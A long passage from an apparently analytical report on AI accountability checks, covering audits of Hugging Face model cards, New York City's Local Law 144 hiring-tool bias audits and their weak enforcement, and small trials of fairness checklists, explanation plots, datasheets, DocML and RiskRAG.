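Keyword searches can misclassify model cards. Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2024), in *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models*, used a different set of keywords to find discussion of ethics. They read a sample of 243 Hugging Face cards that their search had flagged and found that 88 (36%) had nothing to do with ethics. Some used "bias" in its statistical sense, and many contained the word "disclaimer" only in a note that Hugging Face staff had written the card. Liang and colleagues' search may have been more accurate, but their percentages are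 still estimates.

In *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets*, Lang Oreamuno, Khan and colleagues (2023) hand-sorted a random sample of 378 model cards from July 2022. An intended use heading appeared on 52.4% of the cards, but 31% of the cards had the heading with nothing under it. Only 6.9% had a section on metrics, and one card had a section called ethical considerations.

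### Adding cards to 42 models

Liang and colleagues also ran an experiment to test whether adding detailed model cards affects downloads. One of them, a Hugging Face employee, wrote cards for 42 popular models that had no card or a very short one, spending about 40 minutes on each. The team uploaded the cards in two batches in November 2022 and measured average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after, using 92 similar models as a comparison group.

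Downloads of the 16 models in the second batch rose by 29% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while the comparison models showed no significant change. Downloads of the 26 models in the first batch rose by 2.2%, nearly the same as the 2.4% rise in their comparison group.

The experiment produced one encouraging result in 16 models, but not in the other 26. Liang and colleagues suggest that Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect in the first batch. This isn't convincing, because the holiday fell on 24 November that year, within three weeks of both uploads, and should have affected the comparison models as well.

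Even a reliable rise in downloads would show only that cards attract users. Adding the cards did not change the models, and 40 minutes is enough time to collect what people already know about a model but hardly enough to test it. More downloads would at least give developers a reason to write cards. Tang, Li and colleagues interviewed 17 developers who had published generative models for *Navigating Uncertainties* (2025). Two of them, whose teams had carefully documented bias and limitations, said that readers showed little interest in those sections.

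### Risk sections that nobody filled in

Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, searched the 461,181 model cards on Hugging Face in July 2024 for sections on risks, limitations, bias, misuse and similar topics. They then used a language model to extract each risk from those sections and reviewed its output themselves.

| Cards in July 2024 | Number | Share of all cards |
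|---|---|---|
| All cards | 461,181 | 100% |
| Cards with a section on risks | 64,116 | 13.9% |
| Cards with actual information about risks | 9,668 | 2.1% |
| Cards with risk text not copied from another card | 2,672 | 0.6% |

About 85% of the risk sections had no real content, though an audit that checked only for headings would have counted them all. Almost all of these empty sections, 52,983 of 54,448, still contained the default template, which asks the developer to describe the risks. Most of the others referred the reader to another card.

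Rao and colleagues applied the same method to the cards from October 2022 and found 4,179 with real information about risks, or 13% of the total. In less than two years, the number of such cards more than doubled, but the total number of cards grew much faster, so the share fell to 2%.

Rao and colleagues suspect that many new models are adaptations of older ones and reuse text from their documentation. Reusing the text is reasonable if the new model behaves like the original, but fine-tuning (training an existing model further on new data) can change its behaviour a great deal. Tang and colleagues cite an industry study in which some fine-tuned versions were 21 times more likely than the original to produce toxic content, an increase that a risk section copied from the original would not have covered.

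Rao and colleagues catalogued 2,863 risks after removing duplicates. About 44% concerned discrimination or toxic content, and 35% concerned a lack of capability or robustness. Fewer than 1% of the risks that developers reported concerned a lack of transparency or interpretability. So developers who write about risks cover the issues that fairness and robustness checks address, but rarely mention those that explanation checks address.

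Many of the documentation entries would be of little use in a check because they are too vague. A reviewer can't test a warning that a model "makes mistakes", but could test a warning that it performs worse on images with JPEG artefacts, the blocky distortions caused by compression.

Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) report much more favourable results in *AI Transparency Atlas*. Of the 100 Hugging Face cards they examined, roughly 60% covered bias and fairness and 65% covered safety evaluation. But they counted superficial mentions as coverage, and their sample was much smaller than Rao and colleagues'. The two audits are compatible if most well-known models come with some remark about bias and most obscure ones don't.

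### Fields that came out at zero

*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face Models* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, July 2026) assesses each of the 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads, using a free tool from OWASP, a software security organisation. The tool produces an AI bill of materials, a machine-readable list of a model's data, licence, documentation and other components, and scores the list's completeness out of 100.

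The average score was 54. The model-card content portion of the score averaged only 20%, and seven of its fields were empty for every model: intended use, ethical considerations, metrics, explainability, information about training, information about the application, and use of sensitive personal information.

The tool found no description of intended use for any of 97,940 popular models, which is not believable. Four years earlier, Lang Oreamuno and colleagues had found a heading for intended use on about half of the model cards they examined. If just one model in 1,000 still had such a section, the tool should have found about 98.

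The tool probably missed information that was there. Developers don't use standard headings, and Mamirov and colleagues found information about usage under 97 different names. OWASP says on the tool's page that much of the information about models is unstructured. In *Evolving AI Transparency* (2025), OWASP said that work to improve field checks and automated extraction was still under way.

Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's limitations may affect which fields appear. They checked 100 of the results by hand against the tool's reports, not against the original cards. This check could catch errors in copying the scores but not sections that the tool had missed.

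Other audits help to separate real gaps from errors by the tool:

| Field | Models where the tool found it | Most likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | 73.1% | Mostly a real gap, because Hugging Face stores licences as separate labels |
| Training datasets | 39.4% | Partly a real gap, though some developers name their data only in the text |
| Technical limitations | 16.7% | A minimum, but close to the 17.4% that Liang and colleagues found |
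| Safety risk assessment | 9.8% | A minimum |
| Intended use | 0% | An error, since about half of the cards sorted by hand had the heading |
| Metrics | 0% | An error, since 6.9% of the cards sorted by hand had the section |
| Ethical considerations | 0% | An error, though the heading really is rare |
| Explainability | 0% | Probably an error, since nearly 20 of Mamirov and colleagues' 100 cards covered it |

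Counts of ethical considerations are the hardest to interpret, because developers may discuss ethics under another heading. Gao and colleagues used keywords to identify possible discussions of ethics in 656 of 1,869 cards from the most downloaded models. If 36% of those were false positives, about 420 cards, or 22%, had some discussion of ethics. Lang Oreamuno and colleagues found an ethical considerations heading on only one of 378 cards.

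The study's comparisons between models are more trustworthy than its totals, because the tool's errors affect both groups being compared. The study found technical limitations documented for 49% of the models that listed both a research paper and a dataset, and for 7% of those that listed neither. Some of that difference may arise because researchers use more standard headings, but it is probably too large for that to explain all of it.

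The zeros would matter a lot if a company required a minimum score before launch. A developer could have raised a model's score by adding a link to a research paper, but not by writing a careful account of the model's intended use. No model scored above 68.7, so a pass mark of 70 would have blocked all 97,940 models.

### Documentation inside companies

None of these audits covers the files that a bank or hospital keeps for its own staff. Winecoff and Bogen warn against confusing published documentation with internal records, because a company can have complete records and publish none of them. They reviewed 37 proposals for documenting AI and 22 studies of how people used such documents.

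Tang and colleagues summarise two 2022 studies of documentation inside organisations. Heger and co-authors found that practitioners struggled to decide what to include, whom to write for and how much detail to give. Chang and Custis found that weak incentives and a lack of organisational support were common obstacles to good documentation.

The incentives are weak partly because the person who writes the document is rarely the one who benefits from it. If the invented bank's data scientist works on a card for two days, she saves the validators time but has two fewer days to improve the model. Winecoff and Bogen found that practitioners often thought documentation counted less toward their evaluations and promotions than product work. Companies rarely made it a priority unless a regulator or client asked for it. Under pressure, staff copied text from documents about other systems or left questions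 blank.

A manager could make documentation part of each team's performance targets, but the target would have to depend on what a reader can do with the model card. If it counted completed sections, staff would still have the same reason to copy text, and a careless count would include thousands of untouched templates like those on Hugging Face.

Software can insert accuracy figures and dates into model documentation, and researchers have built aids such as DocML, from *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022), and RiskRAG, which suggests risks for the developer to consider. But software can't easily supply the reasons for a decision, such as why the bank chose a cut-off of 620. Winecoff and Bogen point out that reviewers often need those reasons most, and that the parts people must update by hand are the most likely to go out of date.

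Documentation could improve how a company governs its models in four ways. At a hypothetical bank, validators could learn from the model card that the training data left out every applicant the bank had refused. The lawyers and the data scientist could use the card to discuss the same figures. Writing the section on ethical considerations could prompt the data scientist to think about the gap between groups, and keeping good records could make testing more careful and a later audit easier.

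All four are plausible, but Winecoff and Bogen found little direct evidence that documentation improves governance. Each also depends on someone else using the card. The justification memo that lenders write for regulators has an advantage because an examiner may read it and ask for the tests behind it.

### What a missing section proves

A developer may have tested a model for bias even if the model card has no section on it. Tang and colleagues' interviews include examples of developers who had run the test and others who hadn't.

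One participant, who worked for a start-up that makes efficient language models, thought it was technically possible to measure bias or made-up answers. But his company had put efficiency first, so the section was missing because the company had not run the tests. He said it evaluated models much more extensively for particular customers, to show that they worked in the uses those customers cared about. The company therefore does more testing than its public cards show.

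Others deliberately held information back. One feared that publishing a dataset would help competitors, and another asked "why would anyone want to share their weaknesses". A third worked at a company where a vice-president had to approve the release of any dataset, a requirement that controlled what outsiders could learn about the data.

A missing section is stronger evidence that no test was run when developers publish most of the tests they run. Suppose developers tested 50 of 100 models for bias and published the results for 15. Of the 85 model cards without results, 35 (41%) would belong to tested models. If the developers had published results for 45 of the 50, only 5 of the 55 cards without results (9%) would belong to tested models.

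A blank section is therefore much stronger evidence that a test was not run if the company requires staff to record every test. If the invented bank has this rule and its validators find no approval rates on the card, they can reasonably assume that nobody calculated them, and should refuse to proceed until someone does. An outsider who finds the same blank on Hugging Face can only ask the developer whether the rates were calculated.

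A completed section has limits too. One participant chose to test a model for bias with a well-known set of face images, partly because the test was easy to run and other developers had used it. The result belongs on the card, but a hospital couldn't use it to judge whether the model works equally well for its own patients. The start-up advised users on its card to check the model again in their final application.

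These audits used snapshots, so they treated a card written before release the same as one written after complaints. Because Hugging Face keeps earlier versions of each model's files, a researcher could check whether the developer added the evaluation results before releasing the model, on the same day or months later.

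## Checks on compliance with New York City's hiring-tool law

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021 and put into effect in July 2023, requires employers to publish the results of a fairness check on some hiring tools. Employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them, so in practice a missing result means almost as little as a blank section in a model card, which nobody has to publish.

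### What the law requires

The law covers software that uses machine learning or similar methods to score, rank or categorize candidates, if the result substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion. Under the city's rules, a tool meets this test only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. If an employer combines a tool's score with a recruiter's rating, the law covers the tool when the score counts for 60%, but probably not when each counts for half.

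An employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on the jobs section of its website. It must also tell candidates about the tool and how to request an alternative, although it has to provide one only if another law, such as disability law, requires it. The employer has these duties even if it rents the tool from a vendor, as most do.

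Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, but the law doesn't specify whether violations are counted by tool, applicant or job advert. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mostly by responding to complaints.

The law bars employers from using a covered tool without an audit, but it sets no passing score. An employer that publishes an adverse impact ratio of 0.40 can keep using the tool under this law, though other discrimination laws still apply.

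### What the audit calculates

The auditor calculates the share of each group that the tool selects or, if the tool scores people, the share that scores above the median for all applicants. The auditor then uses these rates to calculate each group's adverse impact ratio. The audit covers sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two, but not age or disability. Two sexes and seven racial or ethnic categories give 23 ratios (2 + 7 + 14).

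Scoring above the median can be a poor guide to who gets a job. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, and 260 men and 240 women score above the median. The rates are 52% and 48%, so the published audit would show a ratio of 0.92. If the employer interviews only the top 100, and 65 of them are men, the interview rates are 13% and 7%, for a ratio of 0.54.

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) collected every audit the team could find up to November 2024, 116 of them, and found problems with the data. An auditor may pool records from several employers and kinds of job. Imagine a tool that selects 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women for warehouse jobs, and the reverse for office jobs. In each job, the lower selection rate is 0.60 of the higher one, but in the pooled data men and women are both selected 40% of the time, so the ratio is 1.0. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI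 hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, reports a Stanford study's finding that a tool could pass an audit and still discriminate by race and role. Pooling is one way this could happen.

An employer that has never used a tool has no records of its own, so an audit before launch has to use other employers' records or test data. Gerchick and colleagues found test data in 16% of the audit reports. Some auditors had given made-up applicants random scores, so those audits did not measure how the tool treats real applicants.

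In 83% of the audits, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, for a ratio of 0.90, and another 30 applicants didn't state their sex. If all 30 were women and the tool selected them, the ratio would rise to 1.15. If it rejected them, the women's rate would be 45 ÷ 130, or 35%, and the ratio would fall to 0.69. Gerchick and colleagues applied this last, extreme assumption to the audits that disclosed how much data was missing, and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The figure was 28% under the milder assumption that applicants with missing data resembled the others.

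### A search of 391 employers

*Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a job seeker could find these audits. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each.

| Employers | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
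| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only 11 employers had posted both, and about 370 had posted neither. Most of the employers hire Cornell graduates, so the results may not apply to restaurants or warehouses. The researchers also included employers whose audits they had found in an earlier search, so 5% is probably an overestimate for employers of this kind. But the students didn't submit applications, so they couldn't see notices that employers send only to applicants.

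It is tempting to conclude that 95% of these employers were breaking the law. Wright and colleagues explain why nobody can say that. They list seven possible reasons for an empty search, and not all of them involve a breach:

| Why a search might find nothing | Has the employer broken the law? |
|---|---|
| It uses no automated hiring tool | No |
| It uses a tool but hasn't heard of the law | Yes, if the law covers the tool |
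| It has decided that the law doesn't cover its tool | Only if it is wrong |
| It is still looking or waiting for an auditor | Yes, if it already uses a covered tool |
| It has an audit but keeps it private to reduce legal risk | Yes, if it uses a covered tool |
| It sends the notice by email or post | No, as far as the notice is concerned |
| It posted the documents somewhere hard to find | Possibly, because the audit must be easy to see |

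"Null compliance" describes cases where an employer doesn't visibly comply and the public can't tell whether it is breaking the law or isn't covered by it. Outsiders can count the employers that visibly comply, but they can't calculate a rate of non-compliance because they don't know how many employers the law covers.

The researchers also emailed the employers, and 26 replied. Twenty-three said the law didn't apply to them, and two supplied audits that the students had missed. One said it used automated tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City to comply with the law. This is rare evidence that a required check changed which tools an employer used, though the employer avoided the check rather than improving its tools.

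### What the auditors said

For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 17 people working with the law, mostly auditors, between July 2023 and January 2024. The interviewees agreed that the definition of a covered tool was a serious weakness, and one said it "creates huge loopholes". Those who knew how the city had drafted the law said that vendors and large employers had lobbied to narrow the definition. Auditors have a reason to want a wider definition, because they profit when more employers need an audit. But the public comments on the draft rules support the interviewees' account. Civil society groups warned that the "substantially assist" wording would let employers declare themselves exempt. Industry asked the city to keep the wording, and the city kept it.

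Auditors also had trouble getting data. The employer has to arrange the audit, but the vendor often holds the records and has no duty to hand them over. One auditor described having to be "kind of aggressive" with vendors, and others mentioned non-disclosure agreements. Some clients had never collected data on sex or ethnicity and believed this meant their tools couldn't be biased. One client assumed that half of its applicants were women because about half of Americans are. Auditors said others guessed people's race or sex from their names, although the city's rules forbid it.

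The auditor also has a lot of freedom. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the rules don't specify how auditors get access to a tool, what evidence they collect or how they interpret it. An audit can leave out particular periods if the summary discloses this. One of Groves and colleagues' interviewees said that a dishonest auditor could easily pick records that "would give stellar results", so even a published ratio of 0.95 deserves some caution.

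### The Comptroller's audit of enforcement

The New York State Comptroller, whose office audits state and local government, examined how the city enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. In a December 2025 report, the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

The department had received only two complaints in two years, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a post by an IT services firm. When the Comptroller's staff made 12 test calls to the city's helpline, operators sent only three to the right place. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one operator told a caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. Even a perfect helpline might have received few complaints,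 because candidates rarely know that a tool scored them or how much weight the employer gave the score.

The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors found 17 potential violations at the same companies, involving matters such as the independence of the companies' auditors, the data and public posting. The department had identified all 32 companies from their published audits. Some of those audits were therefore probably defective, but the review did not cover employers that posted none.

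The city replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but the department had hardly looked for any. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including clearer instructions for complaints and closer checks of published audits. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to create a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to commit to investigating all 17 cases.

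Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gives the department no power to investigate on its own initiative. The Comptroller later concluded that the department has this power but rarely used it, unlike the lending regulators that Black and colleagues describe. The city's reply supports the Comptroller's reading, because the city blamed limited resources rather than limited powers.

### A tougher department in 2026

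Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became the department's commissioner in early 2026. Under him, the department has more money and staff than before, and a new research and analytics division. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) lists algorithmic decision-making among his early priorities and advises companies to make an inventory of their automated hiring tools. In the autumn, Levine set out an AI strategy that stressed enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*.

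These changes weaken the excuse about resources, but the department still has to divide its attention between hiring tools and other work. Much of the work WilmerHale describes concerns shoppers rather than job seekers, and includes action on personalised prices, hidden fees and subscriptions that are hard to cancel.

### Why so few audits are visible

It is almost impossible to tell from outside whether an employer that posts no audit falls outside the law's narrow definition or has wrongly decided that it does. For example, an employer that gives its tool exactly half the weight in a decision posts nothing, as does one that wrongly claims to do so. Twenty-three employers said the law didn't apply to them, though some may have used no tool at all. Their replies make it likely that the law's scope explains many of the missing audits, but checking whether each employer read the law correctly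 would require examining how it makes decisions.

Several auditors gave more direct evidence that employers fear publishing a disparity. They said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues also know of an employer that took down an audit with ratios below 0.8 in two areas, though the employer may have stopped using the tool. Employers can have a financial reason to withhold an audit. A single violation every day for a year would cost at most $547,500 in fines. If publishing a bad ratio adds one percentage point to the chance of losing a $5 million lawsuit, the expected cost of publishing is $50,000. Keeping the audit private is then cheaper unless the chance of the maximum fine is above about 9%.

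Fear of lawsuits doesn't stop every employer from publishing a low ratio, though employers may still hide the worst results. Gerchick and colleagues found that 53% of audits included at least one ratio below 0.8. Earlier, Wright and colleagues had found only nine such ratios among the 386 they collected. That seemed to be further evidence that employers were withholding low ratios, because auditors told Groves and colleagues that many tools on the market fall below 0.8. The two findings are compatible, because Wright and colleagues counted ratios and Gerchick and colleagues counted audits. The 386 ratios came from 13 reports, or about 30 each, so if the low ones were scattered at random, about half of the reports would contain at least one.

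Weak enforcement is the best documented of the four explanations, and it is compatible with the others because it lets an employer misread the definition or hide an audit at little risk. If the auditors are right that several of their clients withheld finished audits, the evidence rules out the most innocent account, in which nearly every employer that has published no audit either has no covered tool or is still waiting for an auditor. The evidence can't show how many employers belong in each group.

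Two policy changes would each lead to more published audits, so a rise after 2026 wouldn't show which had mattered. The city has made it riskier to withhold an audit, and the federal retreat from disparate impact has probably made it less risky to publish one. Private lawsuits remain a threat. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) describes one against Workday that tests whether software vendors can face discrimination claims too.

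The department could get a much better answer by asking 100 employers, chosen at random from those that have posted nothing, what tools they use, how much weight they give the tools' scores and whether they have an unpublished audit.

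## Trials of checklists, explanation tools and documentation aids

New York's hiring law took effect for every employer at once, so nobody can compare employers that had to publish an audit with similar employers that didn't. A controlled trial avoids this problem by giving a check to only some participants, ideally chosen at random. Deng and colleagues found very few such trials, but researchers have tried out checks in workshops and short online tasks, some with a comparison group.

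### A checklist with no pass mark

People often ignore or misuse checklists they didn't help write. Airline pilots skipped items they thought redundant, and misused checklists contributed to several crashes in the 1980s. Surgeons at first refused to use theirs. Madaio, Stark and colleagues therefore developed a fairness checklist with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies (*Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, 2020).

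The researchers held 14 interviews while drafting the checklist, then took the draft to eight workshops and a revised version to 19 more, most of which had only one participant. Participants stuck notes beside items they wanted to change and coloured dots on items that would be easy or hard for their team. They expected it to be especially hard to get the views of the different groups a system affects and to monitor fairness after launch. Product teams typically monitored measures such as revenue and speed after launch but not fairness, even if they had tested for it beforehand.

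The finished checklist covers six stages of a product's life, from the first idea to changes after launch. It has no pass mark. Some participants had feared that a required number would be easy to game, so each team defines its own fairness criteria. A team that finds a harm it can't fix before launch is supposed to write down why and consider abandoning the product, but it can complete this item and still carry on.

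The invented bank, with its ratio of 0.75, could therefore complete the checklist by setting its own criterion at 0.70 and passing, or by setting it at 0.80, failing, recording the reason and launching anyway. Madaio and colleagues designed the checklist to start discussions, much as structural engineers use checklists to make sure that the right people have met to talk about risks. These discussions are a good way to find problems nobody has thought of, but a company that wants to stop unfair products from launching needs a separate rule.

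Participants hoped a checklist would at least make it safer to object. One described having to be "this annoying squeaky wheel" because no stage of the process asked people to raise concerns. Another recalled that teams used to launch products despite accessibility problems, "and now they definitely block shipping". This one person's recollection suggests that a checklist can become a launch requirement if managers decide to enforce it.

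Madaio and colleagues planned to pilot the checklist with product teams. Their 2020 study recorded what people thought of the checklist before they had used it on a product.

### Who adapts the checklist, and what they change

The researchers intended for teams to adapt the checklist to their own products. In *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, Madaio, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked 13 practitioners from seven organisations how they would adapt it. In interviews of about an hour, each person marked up the checklist for a real project and sketched how their team would use it.

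Three of the 13 participants had used the checklist before, and one other had used a different ethics checklist. The rest described what they would do. Deng and colleagues cite this study as evidence that practitioners now build fairness checklists into their daily work. The evidence is weak because most participants adapted the checklist only when an interviewer asked them to.

Participants mostly expected a product manager to adapt the checklist, with data scientists advising on which parts applied. Far fewer mentioned bringing in outside experts such as doctors or nurses. They described several kinds of changes:

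- **Adding rules from their own field.** A team working on health care added the protection of patients' medical information.
- **Regrouping the items.** One participant would have sorted them by theme, because work on the same theme comes up at different times.
- **Turning questions into tasks.** The same participant loved a question about who gains or loses power through the system, but expected colleagues to ask what they should do about it.
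- **Attaching it to existing reviews.** Some would have added it to a privacy review, so that teams didn't feel they faced yet another form.

One participant asked whether a team could skip whole stages that weren't relevant. The researchers report that teams had to decide what to remove and that these decisions were often contentious. They don't list the dropped items, so we can't tell whether teams cut the irrelevant ones or the difficult ones. At the invented bank, a product manager facing a 1 March launch might delete the item on monitoring fairness after launch because the lending team has no demographic data. The bank could then complete the checklist without a plan to find out whether the gap widens.

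Removing an item can also cause trouble later. Madaio and colleagues describe a case from Pushkarna and co-authors in which a team documented one dataset, then reused the form for another that seemed similar. The form lacked sections that were highly relevant to the second dataset, so the team left them out again.

Adapting the checklist together had some benefits. The health care team discussed it at the start of each project, sometimes as part of a half-day meeting. If someone later objected to including race or gender in a model, colleagues could remind them that the team had agreed to it because, without that data, they couldn't measure the model's effect on different groups.

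No one was clearly responsible for the final decision. One participant asked who could make the final call, "like 'Go' versus 'No-go'", after a test had found a gap between groups. Several wanted someone to approve the completed checklist, but most didn't think they had a colleague with enough expertise. The participant from the health care team preferred not to give this role to a compliance officer, because staff would then fill in the checklist as "busywork".

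Both views make sense, because a checklist meant to prompt discussion serves a different purpose from a rule that can stop a launch. The hypothetical bank could use the long checklist when it starts building the model, without grading the answers. It could then require two or three specific results just before launch and name the person who decides whether they are good enough.

### Data scientists who misread the plots

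The simplest explanation check is whether the team has produced a plot showing which inputs drive the model. In 2020, Kaur and co-authors studied whether data scientists could use such plots to find common faults in a model. They watched 11 data scientists at work and surveyed 197. The study covered SHAP and a tool for generalised additive models, which give each input its own curve and add the results. According to Deng and colleagues, the data scientists put too much trust in plots they didn't fully understand, and so explained away suspicious behaviour by the model.

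This could happen at the invented bank. Suppose a tenth of its past loans have no recorded income, and someone filled the blanks with the average, $52,000. Most of the blanks belong to long-standing customers who repaid. The model learns that an income of exactly $52,000 strongly predicts repayment, and the plot shows a sharp spike there. A data scientist who trusts the plot might decide that people on middle incomes are unusually careful with money. The data scientist would then be using an accurate plot of the model to justify a fault that the plot should have exposed.

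Plots that summarise a whole model can mislead in another way. SHAP explains one decision at a time. To rank inputs for the whole model, the SHAP software averages the size of each input's contribution across all cases, ignoring whether the input raised or lowered the score. *Summarize with Caution* (2022) describes this method and calls such rankings "makeshift".

| Input | Effect on scores | Average size |
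|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | Adds 20 points for half of applicants, takes 20 off the rest | 20 points |
| Missing phone number | Takes 190 points off 1 applicant in 20, adds 10 for everyone else | 19 points |

In this invented example, the two inputs get bars of nearly the same length. But a change of 20 points matters mainly to applicants near the cut-off, while a missing phone number almost guarantees a refusal. A reviewer who saw only the ranking would have no reason to ask about applicants whose phone number is missing.

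A rule that only requires a plot would pass the bank's model in both examples. A better rule would also require a test of the person who reads the plot. The validators could plant a fault in a copy of the model, give the data scientist its plots and see whether she finds the fault. If she explains it away, they shouldn't rely on her reading of the real model's plots. This would take time, so it makes most sense for high-risk models.

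### Datasheets and noticing ethical problems

Datasheets, which document datasets much as model cards document models, may help engineers notice problems before they build anything. In *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, Boyd (2020) examined machine learning engineers' ethical sensitivity, meaning how readily they notice, analyse and act on the parts of their work that affect society.

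In a related paper from 2021, Boyd asked 23 engineers to think aloud while working with a dataset chosen for its ethical problems. The 11 who also had a datasheet mentioned ethical issues earlier and more often than the 12 who didn't.

This is encouraging, but noticing a problem is only the first part of ethical sensitivity. An engineer may notice that a dataset leaves out everyone the bank refused, mention it, and use the data anyway because no other data exists. The engineers also had a completed datasheet to read. They would have learned little from one as empty as most risk sections on Hugging Face.

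### DocML and prompts to fill in a model card

DocML is designed to get developers to write better documentation. It is an add-on for JupyterLab, a program in which data scientists write code and notes side by side. The add-on shows the model card next to the code, explains what belongs in each section, links to good examples and warns the author about empty sections before exporting the card.

Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023), in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, randomly gave the tool to eight of 16 participants. All the participants first heard about model cards, then had about 20 minutes to choose between two models and improve an incomplete card, and another 20 to build a new model and update the card. Without telling them, the researchers had planted three errors in the original card, where it didn't match the code.

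| Result | With DocML (8 people) | Without DocML (8 people) |
|---|---|---|
| People who added something about ethics | 3 | 0 |
| Planted errors fixed, out of 24 | 9 | 10 |

The ethics result is promising but could easily be luck. If three of the 16 people would have written about ethics anyway, there is a 10% chance that all three would have been in the DocML group. A technical fault also prevented one of the three from using DocML until the end of the second task. If we count that person as working without the tool, the result becomes two out of seven people with DocML against one out of nine without it, and a split at least that favourable to DocML would happen by chance 40% of the time. But that person had seen a DocML tutorial beforehand, so the tool may still have had some influence.

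One participant described the sensitive inputs and how the model might affect two particular groups. The other two wrote that the model used race and ethnicity. A validator could follow up on any of these comments, but none of them is a fairness test.

The errors are a better measure of the card's accuracy, and DocML made no difference to how many were fixed. Most people in both groups fixed only one of the three. DocML made it easier to find the code behind a section, and most people who had it kept their notes and the card consistent, while most of those without it did not. Bhat and colleagues expect these habits to improve documentation over time, which is plausible but can't be tested in a one-hour session. Only five of the 16 participants had used this kind of software professionally.

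### RiskRAG and drafts written by a language model

RiskRAG writes a first draft of the risks for the developer. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *RiskRAG*, built it from the Hugging Face model cards with original risk sections and 649 reports of real incidents involving AI. The tool works in four steps:

1. It finds the model cards and incidents most similar to the new model.
2. A language model turns their contents into a list of short, specific risks and ways to reduce them.
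3. The tool matches each risk to likely uses of the new model, such as screening job applicants.
4. It puts risks higher on the list if they affect more uses or have already caused harm.

The researchers first compared the output of the second step with the risks that developers had listed for 215 popular models. With the settings they chose, RiskRAG found 75% of the developers' risks, but only 20% of the risks it produced matched one on the developers' list. The researchers then checked the ten most downloaded models by hand and found that most of the unmatched risks were relevant ones the developers had left out. Still, someone has to read the draft and remove the risks that don't apply.

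Next, 50 developers compared a RiskRAG report with the risk sections of an ordinary model card. Both described a model that a company might use in hiring. On a five-point scale, the developers rated RiskRAG higher for covering a wide range of risks (4.46 vs. 3.40) and for offering clear ways to reduce them (4.08 vs. 3.08), and 74% preferred it overall. Ratings didn't differ significantly on how easy the risks were to understand or how relevant they were to the task.

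Developers in the study had to write an email asking a manager to approve the model. They had to be candid about its risks but could not recommend against it. The study therefore shows that developers liked the report, but it does not show whether the report would have led anyone to reject a model.

In the last study, 38 developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals chose between two models for a task such as writing subtitles. They then read a risk report and an account of a real failure of a similar system, and could change their choice. Each person did this twice, with different models, once using RiskRAG and once using an ordinary model card.

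Among developers, 82% changed their choice after reading the RiskRAG report, compared with 76% after the ordinary card, a difference of about two people. Among designers, the figures were 70% and 62%, a difference of about three people. Media professionals were no more likely to switch with RiskRAG. The high rates with both kinds of report suggest that something else caused most of the changes. Participants may have switched because of the story of the failure, which in one case was a system that labelled a Black couple as gorillas, or because they were asked to think again.

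RiskRAG had a clearer effect on the reasons people gave. Three of the researchers scored the answers separately and judged that developers and designers identified more risks and explained the trade-offs better with RiskRAG. The improvement for media professionals wasn't statistically significant. Developers and media professionals became less confident after reading a report, but the drop wasn't significantly larger with RiskRAG.

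Better reasons could help a review board judge a team's case for a model. But Rao and colleagues deliberately chose pairs of models with similar strengths and risks, so switching from one to the other wasn't an improvement. Participants also had to pick one of the two, while at a real company the most important effect of a risk report might be a decision to use neither.

### Experiments with engineers and managers

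In a 2020 field experiment by Cowgill and co-authors, about 400 AI engineers each wrote a program to predict how well people would do in maths. The researchers randomly varied the training data, the engineers' incentives, and whether they received a reminder about bias or technical guidance on it. They then tested 8.2 million of the resulting predictions.

Biased training data caused most of the bias in the predictions. About a third of the benefit of better data came from engineers putting more effort into their work when they had it.

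This is a strong argument for checking data early, because a reviewer who first sees a model just before launch can't replace its training data. But the engineers weren't preparing a product for launch, so the experiment can't show how a company would weigh a reduction in bias against the cost of better data.

In a 2022 paper, Cuéllar and co-authors reported an online experiment with more than a thousand American managers, some of whom read about possible AI regulation. Those who did considered safety, privacy, bias and transparency more important than the other managers did, and were less willing to adopt AI. They also wanted to spend more on planning their AI strategy, including its ethics, and less on buying software or training staff to use it.

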